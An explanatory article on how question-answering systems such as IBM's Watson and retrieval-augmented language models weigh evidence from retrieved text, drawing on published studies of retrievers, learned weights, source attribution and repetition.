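# Predictability of AI systems that learn to weigh evidence from large bodies of text

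## How a system answers questions from a large body of text

Some AI systems answer questions by searching a large collection of text and weighing the evidence they find. IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, worked this way, as do chat assistants that search the web before they reply. The builders of these systems don't write the answers, and they mostly rely on a training procedure to learn from examples how much each piece of evidence should count. The predictability of these systems, meaning how well anyone can tell beforehand what they will answer, depends on how they find text and how they use it.

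### From a query to an answer

If someone asks a search-connected assistant how many people have been on the International Space Station, the search brings up several totals, because the number rises with each new crew and old web pages stay online. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes this question in a set of 458 used to study how assistants handle sources that disagree.

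A system's corpus is the collection of text it searches, which here was the part of the web that Google Search covers. Retrieval means finding the parts of a corpus that bear on a question, and in this case it took two steps. First, the search engine returned its top ten results, each with a title, a short snippet and sometimes a date. For the query "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets contained the dates 1933, 1937 and 1955, but only the full articles made clear that these belonged to different events in the company's history. In the second step, Cattan and colleagues therefore fetched the full text of each page and split it into overlapping windows of 512 tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

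The second step was to choose a window from each page. A small neural network converted the question and every window into lists of numbers. For each window, the program multiplied its list by the question's list entry by entry, added up the products, and took a high total as a sign that the window was relevant. The window with the highest total became the page's passage. A language model then received the question, the passages, each page's address, title, snippet and date, and an instruction to cite a source for every sentence.

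Cattan and colleagues print two model-written answers to the space station question. One gives 258 visitors as of May 2022 and adds that other sources put the number at over 260. The other gives 279 as of March 2024 and mentions 258 as an older count. Both cite the fifth search result for the 258, so they probably drew on the same list of results. If so, the first answer left out a newer total from the second result. Each sentence in that answer may match its source, but the reader still gets an outdated number.

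Many disagreements between passages can't be settled by a date, as the space station question can. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, use the example of whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They cut web pages into passages in much the same way, averaging 365 words. One passage, from Medical News Today, reports an observational study that found a 13% higher cancer risk in people who consume large quantities of artificial sweeteners. Another, from Reuters, quotes industry groups that attack a planned warning about aspartame, and notes that an observational study could not prove that aspartame was the cause. Deciding which side a passage supports takes some judgement. Wan and colleagues class the Reuters passage as evidence for "No", although its main news is that an international cancer agency was about to list aspartame as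 possibly carcinogenic.

A person who reads both passages has to decide how much a statistical association should count relative to the objections to it, and a system that answers the question has to do the same somehow. The evidence weight of a piece or type of evidence is how much it moves the system towards an answer.

Such conflicts were common among the 458 questions. Annotators classified 115 as involving conflicting opinions or research outcomes, 62 as involving outdated information, and only five as involving misinformation. These proportions do not apply to everyday searches, because Cattan and colleagues chose questions likely to produce conflicts.

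### Language models with retrieved text

A neural network is a long calculation that turns numbers into other numbers, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. In training, a program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this for a very large number of examples. A language model is a neural network that has learned from text to predict what comes next. To write an answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

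A language model can answer many questions without a corpus because training leaves traces of facts in its parameters. This stored knowledge goes out of date and is hard to inspect or correct. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, connected such a model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Their term "retrieval-augmented generation" (RAG) now covers any system in which a language model receives retrieved passages and writes its answer from them.

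In the original version, a component called the retriever picked out a handful of passages and gave each one a probability. The language model worked out how likely it would be to write a given answer after reading each passage, and the system combined the results:

p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

The sum has one term for each retrieved passage. For example, suppose the retriever gives a 2024 page on the space station a probability of 0.6 and a 2022 page 0.4. If the model would write "279" with probability 0.9 after the first page and 0.1 after the second, the total probability of "279" is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.58.

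Lewis and colleagues trained the retriever and the language model together on questions with known answers, without labeling which passage the system should use. Training adjusted the parameters to make the known answers more probable, so the system learned to prefer whichever passages raised that probability.

Two of their experiments separate the effect of the text the system looks up from the effect of its stored knowledge. In the first, they listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each one. With the 2016 copy of Wikipedia, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 copy, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the copy and the leaders were from different years, accuracy fell to 12% or less. The researchers did not retrain the system between tests, so the change in its answers came only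 from the change in the copy of Wikipedia.

In the second experiment, by contrast, the language model relied partly on what it had learned in training. While the system was writing a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, a passage that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* strongly influenced the first word of the title but had much less influence on the rest. When Lewis and colleagues gave the language model only the words "The Sun" and no passages, it completed the title. On one standard set of questions, the full system also answered correctly in 11.8% of cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer. The retrieved passages therefore do not fully determine what a RAG system writes.

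Newer systems usually drop the explicit sum. Cattan and colleagues describe the standard approach as giving the model the question and all the search results as a single input. The model weighs the passages within its calculations as it writes, so no separate number records how much each passage counted.

Commercial assistants also leave part of the searching to the model. Google tells developers who build on its Gemini models that the model analyses the user's request and determines whether a search could improve the answer. If so, it writes one or more queries. In Google's example, the user asks "Who won the euro 2024?" and the model searches for "UEFA Euro 2024 winner". It might also run a second search for the final score. The model then answers that Spain beat England 2–1, with links to Al Jazeera and to UEFA, the European football association.

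According to Anthropic's guide *Web search tool*, Claude searches for recent events, current prices and other things that change, and answers from stored knowledge when the request concerns established facts or basic science. A question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, and a comparison can take ten or more. In newer versions, the model also writes a short program to filter the results before it reads them. Developers can cap the number of searches, restrict them to certain websites or block others, and write instructions that make the model more or less likely to search. Within those limits, the model chooses what to look up, based on its training.

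### Watson's separate scorers

*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes the corpus Watson used to answer questions, which included encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works. IBM's team added related text from the web beforehand, and Watson had no web access during play. It also had no language model to write its answers.

For each clue, Watson searched this corpus and drew several hundred candidate answers from the results. These were words or phrases that might be correct, such as the title of an article or a name in a passage. A quick filter cut the list to about a hundred. Watson then gathered more evidence for each remaining candidate. More than 50 components, called scorers, each rated one aspect of that evidence. One kind of scorer compared dates, and another compared places. Finally, Watson combined the scores, using weights it had learned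 from earlier questions with known answers, to rank the candidates and estimate how likely the top one was to be right.

Ferrucci and colleagues give the example of a question about which country shares Chile's longest land border. Simple search scores favoured Bolivia because news reports had often covered its border dispute with Chile. Watson ranked Argentina first, based on scores for geography, supporting passages and source reliability.

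Both designs search a corpus and learn how to weigh what they find, but they differ in what an observer can inspect. Watson listed its possible answers to a clue before final scoring began, so it could not choose a correct answer missing from that list. A RAG system composes its answer token by token and can produce a sentence that appears in none of its passages. Each of Watson's evidence scorers also had a known function, so IBM's engineers could chart the scores for Argentina against those for Bolivia and see which ones differed. A language model has no component dedicated to dates or the reliability of sources. If it gives more weight to a newer page than to an older one, that weighting is spread across the same parameters as everything else it has learned.

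### Rules written by hand

Older systems that gave expert advice did not learn their evidence weights. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, is the standard example of an expert system. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* divides such a system into two main parts: a knowledge base, which in MYCIN consisted mostly of if-then rules, and an inference engine, the program that applies them to a case. The rules came from specialists in infectious disease and clinical pharmacology.

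*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes one of these rules, Rule 009. If a bacterium is round and gives a negative result in the Gram stain, a laboratory dye test, the rule concludes that there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism is *Neisseria*. The .8 is an evidence weight, written in the rule where anyone can read it. An expert who thought it too high could change it without changing the rest of the program.

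MYCIN kept a record of every rule it tried, so a doctor could trace each step of its reasoning to a numbered rule or to something the user had entered. In a consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, the program asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN displays the rule that needs the information and the conditions it has already established. The doctor then types HOW, which asks where one of those conditions came from. MYCIN replies that the doctor supplied the Gram stain result in answer to question 11.

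Even with rules like these, tracing an answer afterwards is easier than predicting it. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* credits much of the project's early success to Edward Shortliffe, the student who programmed the prototype. At each meeting, he could quickly show the project's two physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, the consequences of the rules they had just stated. Although the physicians had supplied the rules and could follow and criticise each line of reasoning, seeing the program run still helped them. Hand-written rules did guarantee that a person could find and correct the cause of a surprising conclusion.

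Watson and RAG systems are still partly written by hand. Their designers write the surrounding program, which includes Watson's individual scorers and, in an assistant, the instructions to the model and the limits on its searches. The system retrieves text from the corpus for each question. It learns how much weight to give the evidence. Where a language model writes the answer, the model also draws on knowledge stored during training, and the choice of what to search for is often learned too.

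A designer can read the hand-written part before anyone asks a question, and can read the retrieved passages once the search is done. The learned part consists of numbers that no person chose individually, and a language model has hundreds of millions of them or more. How far can anyone predict what such a system will answer?

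## How Watson learned to weigh evidence

Watson is the easier of the two designs to examine, because IBM's team published the formula it used to combine evidence. Before Watson, IBM had a question-answering system called PIQUANT, which four people had spent six years developing. PIQUANT answered about 33% of questions correctly in the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) tests for such systems, but only 13% of 500 old *Jeopardy!* clues after four weeks of adaptation. According to Ferrucci and colleagues, the team also spent many months adding methods from the research literature, with little effect, before it adopted a new architecture, DeepQA, in late 2007.

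DeepQA's designers assumed that every component would sometimes be wrong, so the system chose its answer using a weighted combination of all the components' scores rather than relying on any one of them.

### From a clue to a hundred candidates

Watson began by analysing the clue, which included parsing the grammar and looking for a word that gave the type of the answer. One clue describes a chess move from the 1500s as "this maneuver", so the answer should be a maneuver (it is castling). Ferrucci and colleagues found 2,500 different types in 20,000 clues, and the 200 most common covered less than half of the clues. About 12% of clues gave no explicit type and used at most a word such as "it" or "this". With that much variety, the team couldn't write separate instructions for each type of answer. Watson could look up the answer directly in a database for fewer than 2% of clues.

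Watson then searched for candidate answers by sending several queries to several search engines. The team tuned this stage to miss as little as possible, even if most of the results were useless. For about 85% of questions, the correct answer was among the top 250 candidates.

A filter cut several hundred candidate answers to about 100 using a few quick scorers, such as one that estimated how likely a candidate was to be of the right type. Candidates that failed skipped the detailed scoring and went straight to the final stage. Training determined both the filter's formula and its threshold, so it affected a candidate's chances well before the final ranking.

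For each candidate that passed, Watson searched again, this time requiring the candidate's name to appear along with words from the clue. The main scorers then rated what it found. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and a scorer that compared dates ruled out Thoreau, who lived in the nineteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Watson's DeepQA Architecture* estimates that a single question could produce about a million numbers, given 100 candidates, 100 pieces of evidence for each and up to 100 scorers. The final stage had to turn these numbers into one ranked list.

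### Nixon or Ford

Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate the scoring with the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". One passage that Watson retrieved reads "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." The answer is Nixon, but the passage also names Ford.

Three of the scorers evaluate this passage in different ways. One counts the words that the clue and the passage share, giving more credit for rare words. Another measures the longest stretches of similar text, such as the date. Both give Ford and Nixon almost identical scores. The third compares logical form, meaning who did what to whom. The clue describes the person who received the pardon, which in the passage is Nixon, so this scorer gives Ford a lower score.

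Watson still needed a way to combine the three. Gondek, Lally and colleagues (2012), in *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA*, give the formula. Watson multiplied each score by a weight, added up the products and a constant, and converted the total into a number between 0 and 1:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = constant + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the x's are the scores, the w's are the evidence weights, and e is about 2.718. A total of 0 gives a confidence of 0.5, and higher totals bring it closer to 1. Statisticians call this method logistic regression.

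The following numbers are invented. Nixon scores 0.9 for word match, 0.8 for sequence match and 0.9 for logical form, while Ford scores 0.95, 0.8 and 0.1. With weights of 1, 1 and 4 and a constant of −4, Nixon's total is 0.9 + 0.8 + 3.6 − 4, or 1.3, which gives a confidence of 0.79. The table compares these weights with a second set.

| Invented weights (word match, sequence match, logical form) | Constant | Nixon | Ford | Top answer |
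|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 4 | −4 | 0.79 | 0.14 | Nixon |
| 2.5, 2.5, 0.1 | −4 | 0.584 | 0.595 | Ford |

The code, the passage and all six scores are the same in both rows. Only the weights differ, and they change the answer.

In this example, the candidates tie on sequence match, so their order depends on Ford's lead of 0.05 in word match and Nixon's lead of 0.8 in logical form. Nixon wins if the weight on logical form is more than one-sixteenth of the weight on word match. In the second row it is only one twenty-fifth, so Ford wins. A person who had read all of the code and the passage would still need the weights to predict which name comes first. Given the weights and the scores, they could work it out with simple arithmetic.

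### Training on old clues

To find the real weights, IBM ran Watson on about 25,000 old *Jeopardy!* clues with known answers. This produced 5.7 million pairs of a question and a candidate answer. Each pair had 550 features, mostly scores, and a label marking the candidate as correct or incorrect. The training program then chose the weights that brought Watson's confidence as close as possible to 1 for correct candidates and 0 for incorrect ones. Roughly, a scorer got a large weight if its scores helped separate right answers from wrong ones beyond what the other scorers already did.

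Gondek and colleagues considered it "difficult, if not impossible" to combine so many scores well by hand. The team also tried more elaborate learning methods, including neural networks and decision trees, but Murdock and Tesauro report in *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson* that the relatively simple logistic regression consistently gave the best results. The formula at the end of the pipeline was therefore easy to understand, but the number of inputs and the way they depended on one another made Watson's answers hard to work out in advance.

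*Tools and Methods for Building Watson* (Brown, Epstein and colleagues, 2013) explains that nobody on the team looked at the clues from which Watson learned its weights or the clues used to test it. The developers studied a separate set when they wanted ideas for improvements. This kept them from designing components around particular training or test questions, and it made the test results more trustworthy.

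Watson also learned different weights for different classes of clue, such as puzzles, multiple-choice questions and questions that asked for a date or a number. The engineers chose these classes by hand, based on where they expected the evidence to need different treatment. Some kinds of clue were too rare for Watson to learn a separate set of weights. Final Jeopardy, the single clue that ends each game, tends to differ from ordinary clues in topic and complexity, but there were far fewer examples of it. For these clues, Watson started with the confidence produced by the general weights and learned how much to adjust it.

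The ranking also took place in seven phases. An early phase kept the best 100 candidates, and a later one reranked only the top five, using weights trained on such shortlists. A score that hardly mattered among 100 candidates could be important for choosing between the last few. The weight Watson gave to dates, for example, therefore depended on both the class of the clue and the phase of the ranking.

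Watson's confidence in a candidate also depended on the other candidates. In addition to each raw score, Watson calculated how many standard deviations the score was above or below the average for all the candidates on that question. Suppose a scorer gives 1 to candidates of the right type and 0 to the rest. If 50 out of 100 candidates are of the right type, each of those is one standard deviation above the average. If only one is, it is almost ten standard deviations above. The reasoning is that a match is stronger evidence when fewer candidates share it. As a result, the same evidence for a candidate could count for more or less depending on what else the search had found.

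These relative scores made only a small, statistically insignificant difference in the team's tests. Better treatment of missing scores helped more, adding 2.4 percentage points to accuracy. Many scorers had nothing to rate on a given question. For instance, a scorer that compared dates needed a date in the clue. Watson recorded when a score was missing and learned a weight for that too, so a missing score could change the ranking.

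### Combining evidence for the same answer

Several candidates could be names for the same thing, such as "John F. Kennedy", "J.F.K." and "Kennedy", and each might have different evidence behind it. Watson merged such candidates before it calculated the final ranking. The merging components made mistakes, which could lead to a wrong answer. If a component merged "J.F.K." with "John F. Kennedy International Airport", Watson usually answered with the name that had ranked higher before the merger.

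That rule worked imperfectly in a practice game. A clue asked what the Lady of the Lake gave to King Arthur. Watson merged "sword" with "Excalibur" and answered "sword", because that form had ranked higher. The host asked for something more specific. Watson had stored the relation between the two names, so it could reply "Excalibur".

The engineers also decided how to combine the scores from several passages about one candidate. For some scorers, they counted only the best passage. For many others, they used a "decaying sum", in which the best passage counts in full, the second-best counts half, the third a quarter, and so on. Two passages that score 0.8 each then add up to 1.2, while four that score 0.4 each add up to only 0.75. A plain sum would give 1.6 in both cases. The engineers had therefore built in a preference for a few good passages over many mediocre ones before training assigned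 any weight to the result.

### What happened when the components changed

Brown and colleagues removed Watson's evidence scorers to measure how much they contributed. On 3,508 clues that Watson had not seen before, the full system answered 71.1% correctly, compared with 50.0% without any of its 50 evidence scorers. But removing any single scorer changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the change was rarely statistically significant.

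This happened because the scorers overlapped. Sixteen of them checked whether a candidate answer was of the right type, and removing all sixteen lowered accuracy by almost five points. Restoring only the best one recovered about three of those points. Many components raised accuracy by two to five points when the researchers added them individually to a much simpler version of Watson. A component's effect therefore depended on which others were present. Ferrucci and colleagues had also noticed during development that an algorithm's impact changed as the team added others that did some of the same work.

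This overlap kept Watson's overall accuracy stable, but individual answers could still change. Brown and colleagues compare two versions of Watson on a question whose correct answer was "Sam". One version ranked "Sam" first and the other ranked it 32nd. The engineers could investigate such a difference after seeing it, using a tool that highlighted the scores on which two versions differed. They relied on large-scale testing to find out what a change to the system would do, and ran more than 7,000 experiments in about four years. They also retrained the weights for each new version of the whole system, so improving one scorer could alter the influence of scorers they had not changed.

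A change in the questions could have a similar effect. In 2008 and again in 2010, IBM's team tested DeepQA on the TREC questions, which are much simpler in form than *Jeopardy!* clues. Some scorers were more useful for these questions and others were less useful. The team used training on TREC questions to set how much each score counted. In the 2010 test, accuracy was 51% before the adaptation and 67% afterwards.

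Those 16 points did not come from the new weights alone. The adaptation also added components from PIQUANT and another system, OpenEphyra, that recognised the types of answer TREC questions called for. In 2010 it also included a step that carried over what the ranking model had learned from *Jeopardy!*. Ferrucci and colleagues do not separate the contributions of these changes, and they note that this was only one adaptation experiment. Still, the result fits the way the system worked. Weights that suited one set of questions were not the best for another, and the team could adjust them by training, without deciding for itself which evidence to trust more. IBM had also begun to adapt DeepQA to medicine, where a wrong answer could do far more harm than in a quiz.

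### "What is Toronto?????"

Watson's best-known mistake came at the end of the first game of its televised match. The game aired on February 14 and 15, 2011. The Final Jeopardy category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. Both human players, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, correctly answered Chicago, whose airports are O'Hare and Midway. Watson answered "What is Toronto?????" According to IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion*, the five question marks indicated very low confidence.

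David Ferrucci, who led the project, explained the answer on IBM's blog. Rashid (2011), in *IBM's Watson Wins in 'Jeopardy,' Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography*, reports his main point, that category names "only weakly suggest" the expected answer, so Watson tended to give them little importance. Heussner (2011), in *Watson Takes Lead in Day 2 of 'Jeopardy! Match*, adds that this resulted from training. Ferrucci said Watson would have given more weight to American cities if the clue itself had contained the words "U.S. city". For the human players, it made no difference whether those words were in the category or the clue.

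Giving category names a low weight was sensible in general. Ferrucci and colleagues had noted in 2010 that some categories are essential for understanding a clue, while others are useless to a computer or even misleading. A category called "tutu much", for example, contained clues about ballet. A program that took every category literally would make many mistakes across thousands of such clues. The low weight helped Watson avoid those mistakes, but it also gave Watson too little reason to reject a Canadian city on this clue.

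Ferrucci also mentioned that several American towns are named Toronto and that the Canadian city's baseball team plays in the American League, both of which might have made Toronto look American. The first is a weak reason because, according to TIME's *Why Did Watson Think Toronto Is A U.S. City on 'Jeopardy!'?*, the Toronto in Illinois is too small to have an airport.

These explanations account for Watson's failure to rule out Toronto, but not for its preference for Toronto over Chicago, which fits the clue on every point. The blog post *Watson, come here, I want you* raises this objection. Toronto's two airports are commonly known as Pearson and Island, and the second is officially named after Billy Bishop, a hero of the First World War. Neither name matches the battle in the clue. Finding the cause would require the scores and weights for both cities, as in the Nixon and Ford example,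 but Ferrucci's explanation, as the press reported it, includes neither.

IBM's team had dealt with a similar problem before. One *Jeopardy!* clue asked for the country that travellers reach by flying into Sunan International Airport. Most texts that mention this airport connect it with Pyongyang, so the evidence for "Pyongyang" could outweigh the fact that Pyongyang is not a country. Gondek and colleagues explain that when a candidate of the wrong type had a suitable relation to one of the right type, such as being located in it, Watson passed the first candidate's scores on to the second. Training determined how much these borrowed scores should count. This helped "North Korea" overtake "Pyongyang", but it could not help "Chicago", because Toronto is not in Chicago.

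Reports differ on how confident Watson was in its answer, "Toronto". Rashid and Heussner both give about 30% in their accounts of Ferrucci's explanation. A second-hand account of a panel discussion with members of the team gives about 13%, with Chicago close behind at about 11%. The 30% figure is better sourced, because it comes from reporters summarising a statement by the project's leader, but neither figure comes with a record of the calculation. The accounts agree that Watson's confidence was low and that Chicago was its second choice.

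Watson could stay silent on an ordinary clue if its confidence was too low, but in Final Jeopardy every player has to answer and can choose only how much to bet. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy*, Watson had $36,681 at that point, while Rutter had $5,400 and Jennings $2,400. Watson bet $947, answered incorrectly, and finished the game with $35,734. Heussner reports that the answer puzzled even Watson's own developers, but the betting program had used Watson's low confidence to keep the loss small. Low confidence did not always mean a wrong answer. Rashid notes that Watson had been only 32% confident in its correct answer to an earlier clue about items stolen from a museum.

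## How language models weigh the documents they retrieve

An engineer with access to Watson's trained weights could look up how much a date scorer counted for a given class of clue. A language model has no list of weights for different kinds of evidence, so researchers infer them from its behaviour. They vary one feature of the evidence, keep the rest the same, and measure how much the answers change.

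A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system weighs evidence in two stages. The retriever first selects the passages the model reads, so a passage it leaves out has no effect on the answer. The model then weighs the selected passages against each other and against what it learned in training.

### What the retriever lets through

A high score from a retriever should mean that the passage helps answer the question. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, using Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked the sentence that states each fact. They built pairs of documents that differed in one respect, with 250 questions for each comparison.

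The retrievers gave higher scores to documents that were short, put the relevant sentence first, repeated the name in the question, or matched its spelling exactly. For a question about when Seyhun was born, two documents both gave the date, but the one that spelled the name "Seyhun" scored higher than the one that called him Houshang Seyhoun.

These preferences could matter more than whether a document contained the answer. For a question about who publishes the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one document repeated the game's name three times without naming a publisher, and the other named Ubisoft in the middle of a text about a Nigerian town. Given pairs like this, even the best retrievers chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. A language model did 34% worse with the documents they preferred than with no documents. Fayyaz and colleagues designed the misleading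 documents to exploit several weaknesses at once, so ordinary search results should rarely be this bad.

Some retrievers also favour text written by language models. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections that pair human-written passages with machine-written versions of the same content. The five retrievers trained on examples that people had marked as relevant to a question ranked the machine-written versions higher in nearly every collection, while the other eight showed no consistent preference. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) also found no consistent preference among retrievers without this kind of training.

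Huang and colleagues then gave three of the neutral or mixed retrievers the same training, and all three shifted towards machine-written text. They trace the shift to the training examples, where the passages that people mark as relevant tend to be more fluent than the rest. Machine-written text also tends to be more fluent, so a retriever can learn to treat fluency as a sign of relevance. However, fluency correlated only weakly with the retrievers' scores, so it is probably one of several such signs. Older retrievers that match keywords instead favour human-written documents when a human wrote the query, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

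The preference for machine-written text was an unintended result of training on a reasonable goal, much like Watson's low weight for category names. These experiments used research retrievers, so they don't show whether commercial search engines have the same preferences.

### Which paragraph wins

An early experiment on the second stage used contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Wan and colleagues had GPT-4 write the questions, then searched Google for pages on both sides. Two language models labelled the side each page took, and the researchers kept the pages on which the models agreed. They called the dataset ConflictingQA, and the version they used to test Meta's LLaMA-2 Chat had 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs.

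In each trial, the model read one paragraph supporting "Yes" and one supporting "No", and was told to use only the information in the text. A paragraph won if the model's answer matched its side. Each pair appeared in both orders, and a paragraph's win rate was the share of trials it won against all its opponents. A paragraph with six opponents would have 12 trials, and nine wins would give it a win rate of 75%. The researchers calculated win rates only for paragraphs with at least five opponents, which left 912.

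The researchers first looked for features that correlated with a high win rate. Ease of reading and variety of vocabulary made no difference. For every model except GPT-4, the paragraph's resemblance to the question mattered most. They measured this resemblance with TAS-B, the small network they had already used to pick the most relevant part of each page, so resemblance to the question affected both which text was selected and which answer the model gave. TAS-B is also one of the five retrievers that Huang and colleagues later found to favour machine-written text.

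A correlation can't show what causes a paragraph to win, so Wan and colleagues also had a language model edit the paragraphs. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end, which should not matter. Adding scientific references or rewriting the text in a more neutral tone did no better than this control, and sometimes did worse. But win rates rose substantially when the paragraph began with "The following text is about the question:" and the question itself, which adds no evidence.

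The researchers also asked the models to rate individual paragraphs from 1 to 5 for how convincing they were. The ratings barely matched the win rates, so a designer could not rely on a model's own ratings to predict which evidence would sway it.

Wan and colleagues tested models that have long been superseded, including Claude Instant, and the models had to choose between two paragraphs by giving a one-word answer. Later experiments use newer models and test factors that this experiment left out, including the models' stored knowledge, the identity of the source and repetition.

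### Stored knowledge against retrieved text

Earlier studies differ widely on how often a model follows a retrieved document that contradicts what it learned in training. In a 2021 study, models kept their original answer about 47% of the time. In a 2024 study, they switched to the document's answer about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the gap to how the studies made their false documents. The first study swapped one name for another in an existing passage, so the surrounding details still fitted the original name. The second used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

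Jeripity Venkata then tested five newer models on 450 factual questions, many of them about films and books. Before a question about an obscure film by Gus Trikonis, for example, the model read a sentence naming David Nutter as the director. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed such false sentences 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. In a second test, the model answered first and then saw the same sentence, introduced as a new source that disagreed. The figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%.

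In this second test, models were more likely to keep their answer if the fact was well known. Llama 4 Maverick changed its answer on 84.6% of questions about the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, but on only 53.8% of questions about those with the most. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that retrieved text is least effective at changing models' answers on facts that change over time or are in dispute, and that this predicts resistance better than popularity does. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, using the number of edits to a subject's database entry as a measure of change. But that test covered facts such as who directed a film, which rarely change, so both results could be right for the facts they cover. If models do resist new information most on changing facts, that is a problem for RAG, because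 people most need up-to-date documents for those facts.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how much a model's own view counts once outside evidence arrives. Their standard of comparison is a Bayesian reasoner, one who starts with a probability for each answer and updates it by the rules of probability. The calculation is easiest with odds, the ratio of two answers' probabilities:

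log(odds after) = w × log(odds before) + effect of the evidence

For a Bayesian reasoner, w is 1, because new evidence adds to the earlier view without erasing any of it. On arithmetic problems, Kawada and Kellis found values of w between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models they measured.

In one of their examples, a faulty calculator reports that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when the correct answer is 127. Suppose, with invented odds, that a model first favours 127 by 8 to 1, and that the calculator's report multiplies the odds of 137 by 4. A Bayesian reasoner would still favour 127 by 2 to 1. With a w of 0.4, the original odds shrink to about 2.3 to 1 before the report has any effect, so 137 ends up ahead with a probability of 64%.

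The value of w varied with the model and the subject, and was higher when a number came from a user than when a tool reported the same number. Across their wider set of twelve models, Kawada and Kellis found that a wrong answer was more persuasive if the model already assigned it a high probability. A source that makes the same mistakes as the model is therefore more dangerous than one that makes random mistakes equally often.

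A model that can check a claim does not necessarily give weight to the check. In one study's logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer in one trial adopted it in 93 to 100% of cases when another trial presented it as outside evidence.

Researchers have also looked for where in the networks this weighing happens. Kawada and Kellis traced the outside answer's influence in a Llama and a Qwen model, and found that it took over about 80% of the way through the layers. Other work has examined attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Some heads seemed to promote the retrieved text and others the stored knowledge. But according to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), later research found that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly. An engineer therefore can't rely on adjusting one head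 to control how much a model uses its stored knowledge.

### Who made the claim

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether the source of a claim affects how language models weigh it. They used 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and asked about invented people, buildings and products so that the models could not rely on stored knowledge. In each of 7,440 cases, the model read two tables that disagreed on one detail, such as a person's nationality, and chose between the two values. The researchers attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, social media user or private person, and measured how much the attribution changed the probability of each answer.

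All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one without. Eleven ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual, and government ranked first overall, followed by newspapers. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. A person's age, sex or academic title had little effect.

Repetition could reverse this order, and the number of times the text appeared mattered much more than the number of people it came from. In one test, a government agency's table appeared once and a single social media user's conflicting table appeared twice. The models favoured the user's version, with an average shift of about 30 percentage points. The shift was about 34 points when the two identical tables came from different users. When one table listed both users as its sources, the shift was only about 6 points, and the models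 still favoured the government's version.

Schuster and colleagues tested models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, all of which have successors, and allowed no step-by-step reasoning. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) included more recent models. In its test, two sources support different answers. One source was right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swap the two track records and leave everything else the same. With two possible answers, a source that is right half the time provides no information, so a Bayesian reasoner would change its choice after every swap.

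| Model | Identified the more reliable source | Change in answers after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

All six models could identify which source had the better record, but they differed greatly in how much the record affected their answers. A user who switched from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Sol would get a system that weighs track records very differently, and a test of whether the models can identify the better source would not reveal the change.

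Even a single model did not always give a feature the same weight. Zhang and colleagues also varied whether two reports came from the same original observation or from separate ones. This changed GPT-6 Sol's answers by 0.7 points in one arrangement of the evidence and by 42 points in another. Watson's weights varied too, but only between classes of clue and phases of ranking that its engineers had defined.

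### Counting the same report twice

Suppose three websites make the same claim, each is right 65% of the time, and the claim initially has even odds of being true. If the sites worked independently, each report multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, and the three together raise the probability to 86%. If two of the sites copied the third, their reports add no evidence, and the probability is 65%.

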